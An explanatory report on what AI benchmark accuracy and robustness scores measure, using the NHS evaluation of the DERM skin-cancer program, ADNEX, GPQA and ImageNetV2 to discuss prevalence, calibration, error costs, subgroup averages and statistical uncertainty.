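# What benchmark scores for accuracy and robustness measure, and what they leave out

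## What do accuracy and robustness scores claim about a system?

Accuracy and robustness are two properties by which developers, buyers and regulators judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An accuracy score is the share of items on a fixed test that a system answers correctly. A robustness score is the share it still answers correctly after the input has been changed, for example by an attacker who alters a few pixels of a picture or a cheap camera that blurs it. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. A hospital that is thinking of buying a system, however, wants to know whether it will work on the hospital's own patients, and a score can be weak evidence of that.

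DERM, a skin-cancer program from the London company Skin Analytics, is now in use in England. Staff photograph a mole or other skin lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM returns a suspected diagnosis. The Associated Press reported on it in *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), whose headline continued "in ruling out cancer". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a figure may mean little by itself. Melanoma, the skin cancer that does the most harm when doctors miss it, is so rare in the general population that a program could score about the same by answering "no melanoma" to every picture, without finding a single case.

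DERM's 99.8% is a negative predictive value, the share of its "not melanoma" answers that were right. It matches a result in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by Edge Health covering 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM marked 26,944 of these as not melanoma, and 26,885 of those answers were right. The figure leaves out every lesion that DERM marked as melanoma, including 5,973 false alarms. Across all the lesions, DERM was right about 82% of the time. Only 835 of them were melanomas, so the program that always answers "no" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Its accuracy would have been some 15 points higher than DERM's, even though it would have missed every melanoma, including the 776 that DERM caught.

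Edge Health had a good reason to report the other number. The health service wanted DERM to identify harmless lesions so that patients could go home, and that use depends on how reliable a "no" is. The difference between DERM and the always-"no" program is larger than their percentages suggest. About one in 40 lesions cleared by the always-"no" program would have been a melanoma, compared with about one in 457 for DERM. DERM still sent 19 of its 59 missed melanomas to a dermatologist because it classified them as other suspicious lesions. The headline also widened the claim from ruling out melanoma to ruling out cancer.

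### What goes into a test

A test item consists of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, the answer that the test counts as correct. Someone has to supply the label, and it can be wrong. In the NHS data, the labels were based on clinicians' diagnoses, supplemented by laboratory examination of tissue. A first biopsy identified one patient's lesion as actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch of skin. When the patient came back, a second biopsy identified it as melanoma. Edge Health could not tell whether the first label was wrong or the lesion had changed in the meantime.

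Most current systems learn from examples, and a system could do well on examples it has already seen by storing the answers. Developers therefore train it on one part of their data, the training set, and score it on another part that they have held out, the test set. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* by Moritz Hardt (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), developers may do anything they like with the training set, and systems are ranked by their test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) says a benchmark for prediction also needs a statement of what to predict, a metric (the rule that turns answers into a score) and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The system has to name the digit, and the best methods now get about 99.87% right.

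Accuracy is the simplest metric. Write *f* for the system, *xᵢ* for the input of item *i*, *yᵢ* for its label and *n* for the number of test items. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the answer agrees with the label and 0 if it does not. The result is an average, and like any average it hides its parts. A missed melanoma costs the system exactly as much as a false alarm, and a system that fails on every patient with dark skin can still score well if the test set holds few of them.

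Scores of this kind have guided AI research since the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, grew tired of grand promises and began to judge progress by performance on shared tasks and unseen data. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates DARPA's first speech-recognition benchmark to 1987. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about ten percentage points on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, which uses the many-layered networks behind today's systems.

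Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should restrict access to their test sets, but they put them on the internet, where thousands of teams tuned their models against the same items. Even so, models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too, although the accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A reliable ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between two designs. But a hospital needs to know how often a system will be wrong, and the best model on a leaderboard may still be wrong too often.

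### Changing the input

A robustness test uses the same items and labels as an accuracy test but alters the inputs. The tester must decide which alterations to allow and whether to score the system on the worst of them or on typical ones.

Worst-case robustness supposes an opponent. For each item the tester considers every allowed version of the input, and the system earns the point only if it answers all of them correctly. With *A(xᵢ)* for the set of allowed versions of input *xᵢ*,

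$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

Testers can't try every version of a photograph, so they run attacks, which are programs that search for a version the system gets wrong. Such a version may still exist even if an attack doesn't find one.

The other approach assumes that no one is trying to make the system fail. The tester applies changes that ordinary use produces, such as blur, poor light or compression, and replaces the minimum in the formula with an average over them. The two scores can differ a great deal on the same system. If a tester makes ten altered copies of one photograph of a mole and the system gets nine right, that item contributes 0.9 to the average-case score and 0 to the worst-case score. The worst-case score matters more for a fraud filter, because fraudsters look for inputs that the system gets wrong.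 The average-case score matters more for a clinic, whose camera mostly produces images like the nine that the system got right.

Both scores keep the original label, so they assume that the change has not altered the correct answer. They also reward consistent answers, even useless ones. A program that always answers "no melanoma" gives the same answer under any blur or attack, so its robust accuracy on the NHS lesions would equal its plain accuracy, 97.5%. DERM's robust accuracy would be much lower, because its plain accuracy is much lower and a system's worst-case score cannot exceed its score on the unaltered pictures when those are among the allowed versions.

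Inputs can also change without anyone altering a picture. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it processes in use. A new hospital may have different cameras, patients with darker skin (the largest groups in the NHS data had skin types 2 and 3, towards the pale end of a six-point scale), or a larger share of patients with the disease. Edge Health's analysts took care over this last point, because a negative predictive value falls as a disease becomes more common. Melanomas made up 2.5% of the lesions in their data, but an average of 19.5% in the studies they reviewed of dermatologists working from images. If DERM's error rates on melanomas and on other lesions stayed the same, its negative predictive value would drop from 99.8% to about 98% in a population like the one in those studies. A negative result would be about nine times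 as likely to be a missed melanoma, even though the program had not become worse at classifying lesions.

### From a score to a purpose

Whether 98% would be good enough depends on what the program is for. This is usually called its intended purpose, which European law defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Under *Recital 74* of the EU AI Act, accuracy and robustness should be appropriate "in light of" that purpose, and accuracy means more than the share of correct answers. Skin Analytics intends DERM for the screening, triage and assessment of lesions already suspected of being cancer. A score from such patients is little evidence of how accurate a phone app would be when healthy people use it to check their freckles.

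Getting from a test score to a purpose takes a chain of inference with four claims in it:

1. The system got this score on these items.
2. It would do about as well on other items of the same kind.
3. It does about as well under the conditions of actual use.
4. Its use brings good results for the people it exists to serve.

Each of these claims follows from the one before it only with added assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who borrow from the theory of psychological testing, argue that this is true of any inference from a measurement, and that the assumptions need support of their own.

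The step from the first claim to the second is the best understood statistically. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify it. First, the test data must be independent of the system, so the system must not, for instance, have been trained on them. Second, the items must be independent draws from a single population. Third, there must be enough items for the average to settle near its true value. DERM does well on the third condition, because there were enough lesions for Edge Health to put the negative predictive value between 99.7% and 99.8%. It meets the second less fully, since the 33,693 lesions came from 29,778 cases, and two moles on the same person are hardly independent. That probably makes little difference here, but it would matter more in a small study with many pictures of each patient.

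The third claim needs data from the place of use, and a large sample from elsewhere doesn't help. DERM's record is better than most in this respect, because its lesions came from ten NHS hospital pathways rather than a dataset assembled for a contest. But conditions of use also include the people around the program. In the early deployments, a dermatologist reviewed all of DERM's findings. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England are now adopting DERM in a form that lets them discharge patients whom no dermatologist has seen. Even if the new photographs resemble the old ones and DERM's error rate stays the same, patients discharged this way will have no dermatologist to catch a melanoma that DERM missed.

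The fourth claim concerns patients. Skin Analytics estimates from modelling that the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment and free 13,500 consultant hours a year. Whether patients benefit depends on how consultants use those hours, how many harmless lesions DERM sends on to them, and what happens to the people it wrongly reassures. Julia Schofield, a consultant dermatologist, writes in NHS England's *Exploring the future* that patients whom DERM clears should get a text message six months later, telling them to check the lesion and how to come back. Such a safeguard could save lives without changing any accuracy score. Measuring its effect requires following patients over time, as Edge Health began to do when it traced 24 lesions that had brought people back an average of 16 months after discharge.

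### Verification and validation

Engineers called the two sides of this gap verification and validation long before machine learning. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. A wheelchair ramp that matches the architect's drawing exactly passes verification, but it fails validation if the drawing specifies a slope too steep for the people who need the ramp.

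A benchmark score is mostly evidence for verification. The specification is, in effect, "agree with these labels on these items", or for robustness, "keep agreeing under these changes". A benchmark test costs little, anyone can repeat it, and it compares rival systems on the same terms, none of which is true of a study that follows patients for years. But the evidence can be no better than the specification. For example, Edge Health suggested a negative predictive value of 99% as a safety target for programs like DERM. Among the NHS referrals, DERM meets this target and the always-"no" program, at 97.5%, does not. In a clinic where fewer than one lesion in a hundred is a melanoma, the always-"no" program would meet it too.

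The word "validation" causes some confusion because machine-learning researchers use "validation set" for the data on which they compare settings while building a model. A developer who has "validated" a model in that sense has not yet shown anything about how it performs in its intended use. Edge Health used the word in a sense closer to the engineers'. The NHS England white paper describes its recommended standards as "a starting point for evaluation and validation", and recommends that hospitals also monitor sensitivity (the share of melanomas that the program catches), false alarms and repeat visits.

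## How do right and wrong answers become an accuracy figure?

A program that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. If it is checking skin lesions for melanoma, a true positive (TP) is a melanoma that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is a melanoma that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless lesion that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless lesion that it clears. The common accuracy figures for yes-or-no systems are all calculated from the counts of these four outcomes, but they differ in which counts they use and how they weight them.

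Suppose a detector correctly identifies 90% of people who have melanoma and 95% of people who don't, and testers try it on two groups of 10,000 people. Half of the first group have melanoma, as can happen when researchers collect similar numbers of pictures with and without it. In the second group only 20 people have it, which is closer to what a public screening program would find.

| Measure | Formula | 5,000 ill | 20 ill |
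|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 4,500 | 18 |
| False negatives | FN | 500 | 2 |
| False positives | FP | 250 | 499 |
| True negatives | TN | 4,750 | 9,481 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 94.7% | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
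| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 92.3% | 6.7% |

Accuracy is higher in the second group, although only 3.5% of the alarms there are right. The reason is prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. With π for prevalence,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}.$$

Sensitivity and specificity count equally toward accuracy when half the people are ill. If only 0.2% are ill, specificity gets 99.8% of the weight, and the number of melanomas the detector catches hardly affects its accuracy. The program that always answers "no" has perfect specificity, so it scores 99.8%.

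Sensitivity leaves out everyone who is healthy, so a program that always answers "yes" gets 100%. Always answering "no" gets 100% for specificity, which leaves out everyone who is ill. The two figures are therefore informative only as a pair. Positive predictive value leaves out the missed melanomas, so a detector that flags one obvious case and clears everybody else gets a perfect score. Patients can still learn something from it that they can't learn from sensitivity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity starts from the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the program gives its answer.

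Balanced accuracy is popular for measuring performance on rare diseases because the program that always answers "no" scores only 50%. But it weights errors in a way that few of its users would choose deliberately. In the second group, one more missed melanoma lowers balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, as much as 499 more false alarms would. In the first group, one missed melanoma counts as much as one false alarm. The weighting depends entirely on how many ill people the testers included, not on how much harm either mistake does.

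F1 combines precision and recall and leaves out the true negatives, so correctly clearing a million more harmless lesions would not change it. It also depends on which answer the tester calls "positive". If harmless lesions count as positive, the same answers in the second group give an F1 of 97.4% instead of 6.7%. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria. Wrong probabilities should not score better on average than the right ones, and a measure should either leave out the consequences of errors or account for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both, a verdict they kept in the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

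### Before the yes or no

Most detectors first compute a score for each lesion and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the imaginary detector sorts the second group into four bands of suspicion:

| Band | With melanoma | Without | Share with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 50 | 19% |
| Raised | 6 | 449 | 1.3% |
| Low | 1 | 1,497 | 0.07% |
| Very low | 1 | 7,984 | 0.01% |

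If the clinic acts on the top two bands, it gets the 18 hits and 499 false alarms in the first table. If it acts only on the high band, sensitivity drops to 60% and specificity rises to 99.5%. If it acts on the top three, sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity drops to 80%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, with ties counting as half. For *m* melanomas with scores *sᵢ* and *h* harmless lesions with scores *sⱼ*,

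$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right).$$

Here it comes to 95.4%. A coin toss would get 50%.

AUC uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then withhold advanced surgery from women who almost certainly had cancer. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, doubt that an average over many thresholds is very useful to someone who will run the system at only one. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider AUC misleading, because it is only meant to measure how well a model separates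 ill people from healthy ones. They recommend reporting it, but never by itself.

AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the predicted outcomes occur. In a calibrated model, 10% of the people who receive an estimate of 10% turn out to have the disease. Suppose the developers of the melanoma detector had calculated its probabilities from the first group, where half the people had melanoma. The four bands would then stand for about 99%, 87%, 25% and 6%. In the second group, the detector would predict about 1,300 melanomas when there are 20, but its AUC would still be 95.4%. Conversely, a program that gave everyone in the second group a probability of 0.2% would be calibrated but would not help in deciding whom to examine.

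The Brier score takes account of both properties. It is the average squared gap between the probability *pᵢ* and the outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 for melanoma and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the second group, the detector scores 0.0018 with the right probabilities for each band and 0.051 with the first group's probabilities. The program that always outputs 0.2% scores 0.0020, barely worse than the well-calibrated detector, because melanomas are so rare in this group that even a constant prediction has little squared error. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence.

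### What each mistake costs

If DERM misses a melanoma, a patient with cancer may be sent home. Its false alarms harm other patients by using up dermatologists' time. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, 120,000 people referred for urgent skin-cancer checks in 2023/24 did not get an answer within the 28-day standard.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula to show how plain accuracy weights false alarms and misses equally. It assigns a loss of *c* to each false alarm and 1 − *c* to each miss. If *c* is one half, every error has a loss of one half, and accuracy is 1 minus twice the average loss. For any other *c*, the system with the highest accuracy may not have the lowest average loss.

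If a lesion has probability *p* of being melanoma, raising an alarm has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*, because the alarm is wrong whenever the lesion is harmless. Clearing the lesion has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *c*). The alarm has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *c*, so the best threshold for a calibrated model is *c*. If a miss is as bad as *k* false alarms, that threshold is 1/(1 + *k*). The table gives the total loss in the second group, counted in false alarms, with the lowest figure in each row in bold.

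| One miss equals | Best threshold | No alarms | High band only | Top two bands | Top three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | **20** | 58 | 501 | 1,997 |
| 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 400 | **210** | 539 | 2,016 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 2,000 | 850 | **699** | 2,096 |
| 2,000 false alarms | 0.05% | 40,000 | 16,050 | 4,499 | **3,996** |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is to switch the detector off. The 90%-sensitivity setting is right if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 20 or 2,000.

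Doctors who use ADNEX often set the threshold for advanced surgery at 10%, which means they will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. Net benefit builds this exchange rate into the score. With *t* for the threshold and *N* for the number of patients,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Van Calster and colleagues calculated net benefit for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. ADNEX scored 0.443, and giving every woman advanced surgery would have scored 0.428. The difference is equivalent to about 14 extra correct decisions to operate per 1,000 women. That is a modest gain for a model with an AUC of 91%, and neither the AUC nor the accuracy would have shown it.

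Recalibrating ADNEX improved its risk estimates but lowered its accuracy. The model had underestimated risk, with 23% more malignant tumors than it predicted. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, more women had an estimated risk above the 10% threshold, so the model missed about 13 fewer cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms. That threshold weighs one missed cancer the same as nine false alarms, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444, while accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. In a simulation with the same threshold, the true probabilities gave an accuracy of 41% and a deliberately distorted set gave 74%, so a developer selecting by accuracy would have picked the distorted set even though its net benefit was less than half as large.

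Net benefit requires the evaluator to choose a threshold, but often nobody knows yet who will use the system or for what. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score for that situation because, apart from a constant factor, it is the average loss over all values of *c* from 0 to 1, using the best threshold for each. Critics had objected that much of this range is absurd, since half of it assumes that a false alarm is worse than a missed cancer. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose a version that averages only over values of *c* that experts consider plausible. Few researchers use the Brier score. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, used in more than half the papers, while the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15%.

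The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, which can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists well-known benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model loses nothing by guessing on such a test, however unsure it is. If a wrong answer instead lost 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it lost 9 points, only when it is more than 90% sure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that train models with this kind of scoring, rewarding correct answers, penalizing wrong ones and giving zero for abstaining. It argues that each fixed penalty produces a model suited to one level of caution, while different users need different levels.

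### Averages that hide a weak group

Even a metric that weights each kind of error correctly is an average over people. Evidence on skin-cancer programs comes mostly from patients with white skin, and only around 3% of the data comes from people with black or brown skin, according to *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, draft guidance from NICE, the institute that advises the health service on new treatments and devices. Suppose the same share holds in the first group of 10,000, so that 300 people have black or brown skin. The detector's 92.5% accuracy could then be the average of 93.5% for the other 9,700 people and 60% for these 300. If it got all 300 wrong, overall accuracy would still be 90.7%.

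Nobody has shown that DERM is less accurate on darker skin. NICE's draft guidance says it is likely to be accurate for black and brown skin, but notes that there is little evidence. Because of this uncertainty, the final guidance says a dermatologist should review patients with the two darkest of the six skin types after DERM has assessed them, as Daly reports in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*.

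An average over tasks has the same weakness. A system that scores 95% on four tasks and 70% on a fifth averages 90%, and so does a system that scores 90% on all five. Weighting each group or task equally gives small groups more influence. In the skin example, it would lower the average to about 77%, but a reader still could not tell which group had the low score. Reporting the separate scores would solve this, but Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers on computer vision and language processing and found such breakdowns rare. They give the example of a vision system that fails to notice pedestrians. Missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road is much more dangerous than missing one on the sidewalk, but both errors lower a single score equally.

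### Four choices

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them against one another, how to measure them on representative data, and what minimum score to require. They argue that all four are value judgements as well as technical decisions.

The need for judgement is easiest to see in the choice of metric, because a metric gives weights to errors whether or not anyone intended it to. Even when the weights are explicit, someone has to decide how many wasted appointments are as bad as a death, and some people deny that the two belong on one scale. Specialists who accept the comparison still disagree about the answer. In a project by Van Calster and colleagues, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 false alarms per cancer found,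 to 40%, which means accepting 1.5.

A developer can combine precision and recall into an F-score, with a parameter that favors one of them, but the parameter has a non-linear effect and outsiders will struggle to tell from it which priorities the developer had. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find a weighted sum easier to interpret. Reporting precision and recall separately is more transparent still, although the developer then has to decide how good each one must be.

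Choosing representative data sounds like a purely statistical matter. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, say, men and women the same in the training and test sets. To do this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once takes a very large dataset. With a smaller one, developers often match each characteristic separately, and the test may then say little about Black women in particular, even if it has the right number of women and the right number of Black patients. Whoever decides what to match also decides whose results will be reliable. (How far chance and wrong labels disturb a score is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

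The pass mark depends on the system's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while one that supports a family doctor might not have to. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* sets DERM a sensitivity target of 95% for melanoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. These targets are sensible, but they come from a judgment about how much it matters to miss each disease, not from the data.

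For urgent cancer referrals in general, NICE recommends action when at least 3% of people with a given set of symptoms turn out to have cancer. Its committee chose that figure after weighing clinical harms and financial costs. By the threshold formula, a 3% threshold means counting a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. In the second group, 3.5% of the imaginary detector's alarms are right, which is just above NICE's threshold. But that 3.5% is an average across two bands, and 455 of the 517 alarms come from the "raised" band, where the risk is 1.3%. Only the 62 people in the high band are above the threshold.

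Even if every figure depends on someone's values, people can use a stated metric to compare systems. Sometimes the values don't affect the result. A detector with higher sensitivity and higher specificity than another is better at every prevalence and under any weighting of the two kinds of error. When one detector has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, a stated metric lets readers who disagree with the weights see what they were. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* relies on this argument. Its ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm done, but harm varies with the application and the user, so it proposes that benchmarks state a penalty in their instructions.

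Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish two uses of evaluation that people in this debate tend to confuse. Learner-centric evaluation compares ways of building models, while application-centric evaluation predicts what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting. Most of the papers they read reported learner-centric evaluations. Using accuracy on a shared test set to predict what will happen in an application requires assuming, among other things, that all failures are equally bad and that the test data resemble the data in use.

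*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), written by a consortium of 73 experts in biomedical imaging, aims to standardize metrics for each type of problem so that the field can track its progress. A user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", recording details such as whether one error is worse than another and how common each class is. A decision tree then leads to a set of metrics. Two programs that outline objects in images could share the same design and still need different tests, because one that plans radiotherapy has to get the edges of a tumor right, while one that tracks cells may only need to find their centers.

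The experts don't agree on everything. *Metrics Reloaded* offers F-scores for some classification problems, but Van Calster, who co-wrote it, advises against F1 for models that support medical decisions. Van Calster and colleagues add that systems must be tested on the same dataset to be compared, which declaring the metric does not ensure. Otherwise a buyer could read "94.7% of alarms correct" in one brochure and "3.5%" in another without suspecting that both described the same detector.

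## How much of an accuracy figure comes from the test itself?

Even when everyone accepts a metric and its weights, a score depends on the test as well as the system. Different questions would have given a different score, the answer key may contain errors, and the system may have seen the questions before.

### Chance in the choice of questions

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a standard test for the large language models behind chatbots. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as the hardest part of a collection of 448 expert-written questions. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two expert checkers both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access.

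Suppose a model gets 80% right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the average over that pool. For a score *s* on *n* independent questions,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{198}} \approx 0.028.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is about 5.6 points, so the interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. If testers drew many fresh sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the pool average. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, a score of 80% would have a margin of 0.7 points.

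The formula is unreliable on very small tests. It gives a score of 20 out of 20 a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known for certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives 84% to 100% for the perfect score on 20 questions. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, so the choice of method hardly matters at that size.

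Related questions add more uncertainty to an accuracy figure because a model's results on them are not independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Suppose one model gets 158 of the 198 questions right and another gets 168. If the two scores are treated as independent, the five-point lead has a margin of 7.5 points and could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so the comparison depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If there are 20 of these and the second model got 15 of them right, the margin shrinks to 4.4 points, and the lead is unlikely to be luck. If there are 50 and it got 30 right, the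 margin is 7.0 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a leaderboard that shows only the totals.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-analyzed a published table of nine models' MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each of the three would pass the usual 5% test by itself, but ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons, and with that many, a few gaps will look real by chance. The re-analysis used only total scores because the individual answers were not available. A paired test on those answers might have confirmed some of the three gaps.

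### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) separates two things people mean by a model's accuracy. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that might have been in it.

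If the two models in the example always repeat their answers, the second certainly has a higher benchmark accuracy, by exactly ten questions. It may not have a higher generalized accuracy, because the gap could come from which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Real models often change their answers when asked again, which makes benchmark accuracy uncertain too, but testers can reduce that uncertainty by repeating each question. Repetition helps much less with generalized accuracy. Miller works out a case in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

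Keller and colleagues also tried out generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences use routinely. In its simplest form, such a model gives each language model *m* an ability *aₘ* and each question *j* a difficulty *dⱼ*, and relates them to the probability *p* of a right answer:

$$\log\frac{p_{mj}}{1-p_{mj}} = a_m - d_j.$$

The analyst treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which stands in for the wider pool. Keller and colleagues applied this method, called a mixed model, to 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The usual standard-error formula gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.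 The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which analysts can only partly check.

The method also revealed patterns that an average score doesn't show. The chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to which questions the models missed. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Compared with the argument task, the models were more consistent on the table task when a question was repeated, and their performance varied more between questions.

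None of these intervals covers a mistake about the pool the questions are meant to represent. The GPQA questions are not a random sample from a list of all similar questions, and no such list exists. One way to find out how much this matters is to build a second test with new questions, following the same procedure.

### ImageNet, rebuilt

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test on which AlexNet became famous. They took new pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and had crowd workers check them using the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Every model scored lower on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose by more than 60%. AlexNet's accuracy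 fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

The order of the models barely changed. Across the whole group, a straight line predicted the new score well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

(Later researchers used lines like this one to define effective robustness, which belongs to the section on changed conditions.)

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. Chance could account for about one point with this many images. If years of tuning against the same public test set had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to benefit, but they lost slightly less than older models. The remaining explanation was a difference in the images themselves. Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original scores by choosing the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so a small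 difference in how people had selected images was enough to move every score by ten points.

Some of that difference came from how the new test was built. Recht and colleagues had matched the new pictures to the old ones by the share of crowd workers who agreed with the label, estimated from about ten workers per picture. With so few workers, a confusing picture sometimes gets a high share by luck. The new candidates included more confusing pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs, so more of these pictures got into the new test by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) showed each picture to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of them accepted the old labels and 80.7% the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

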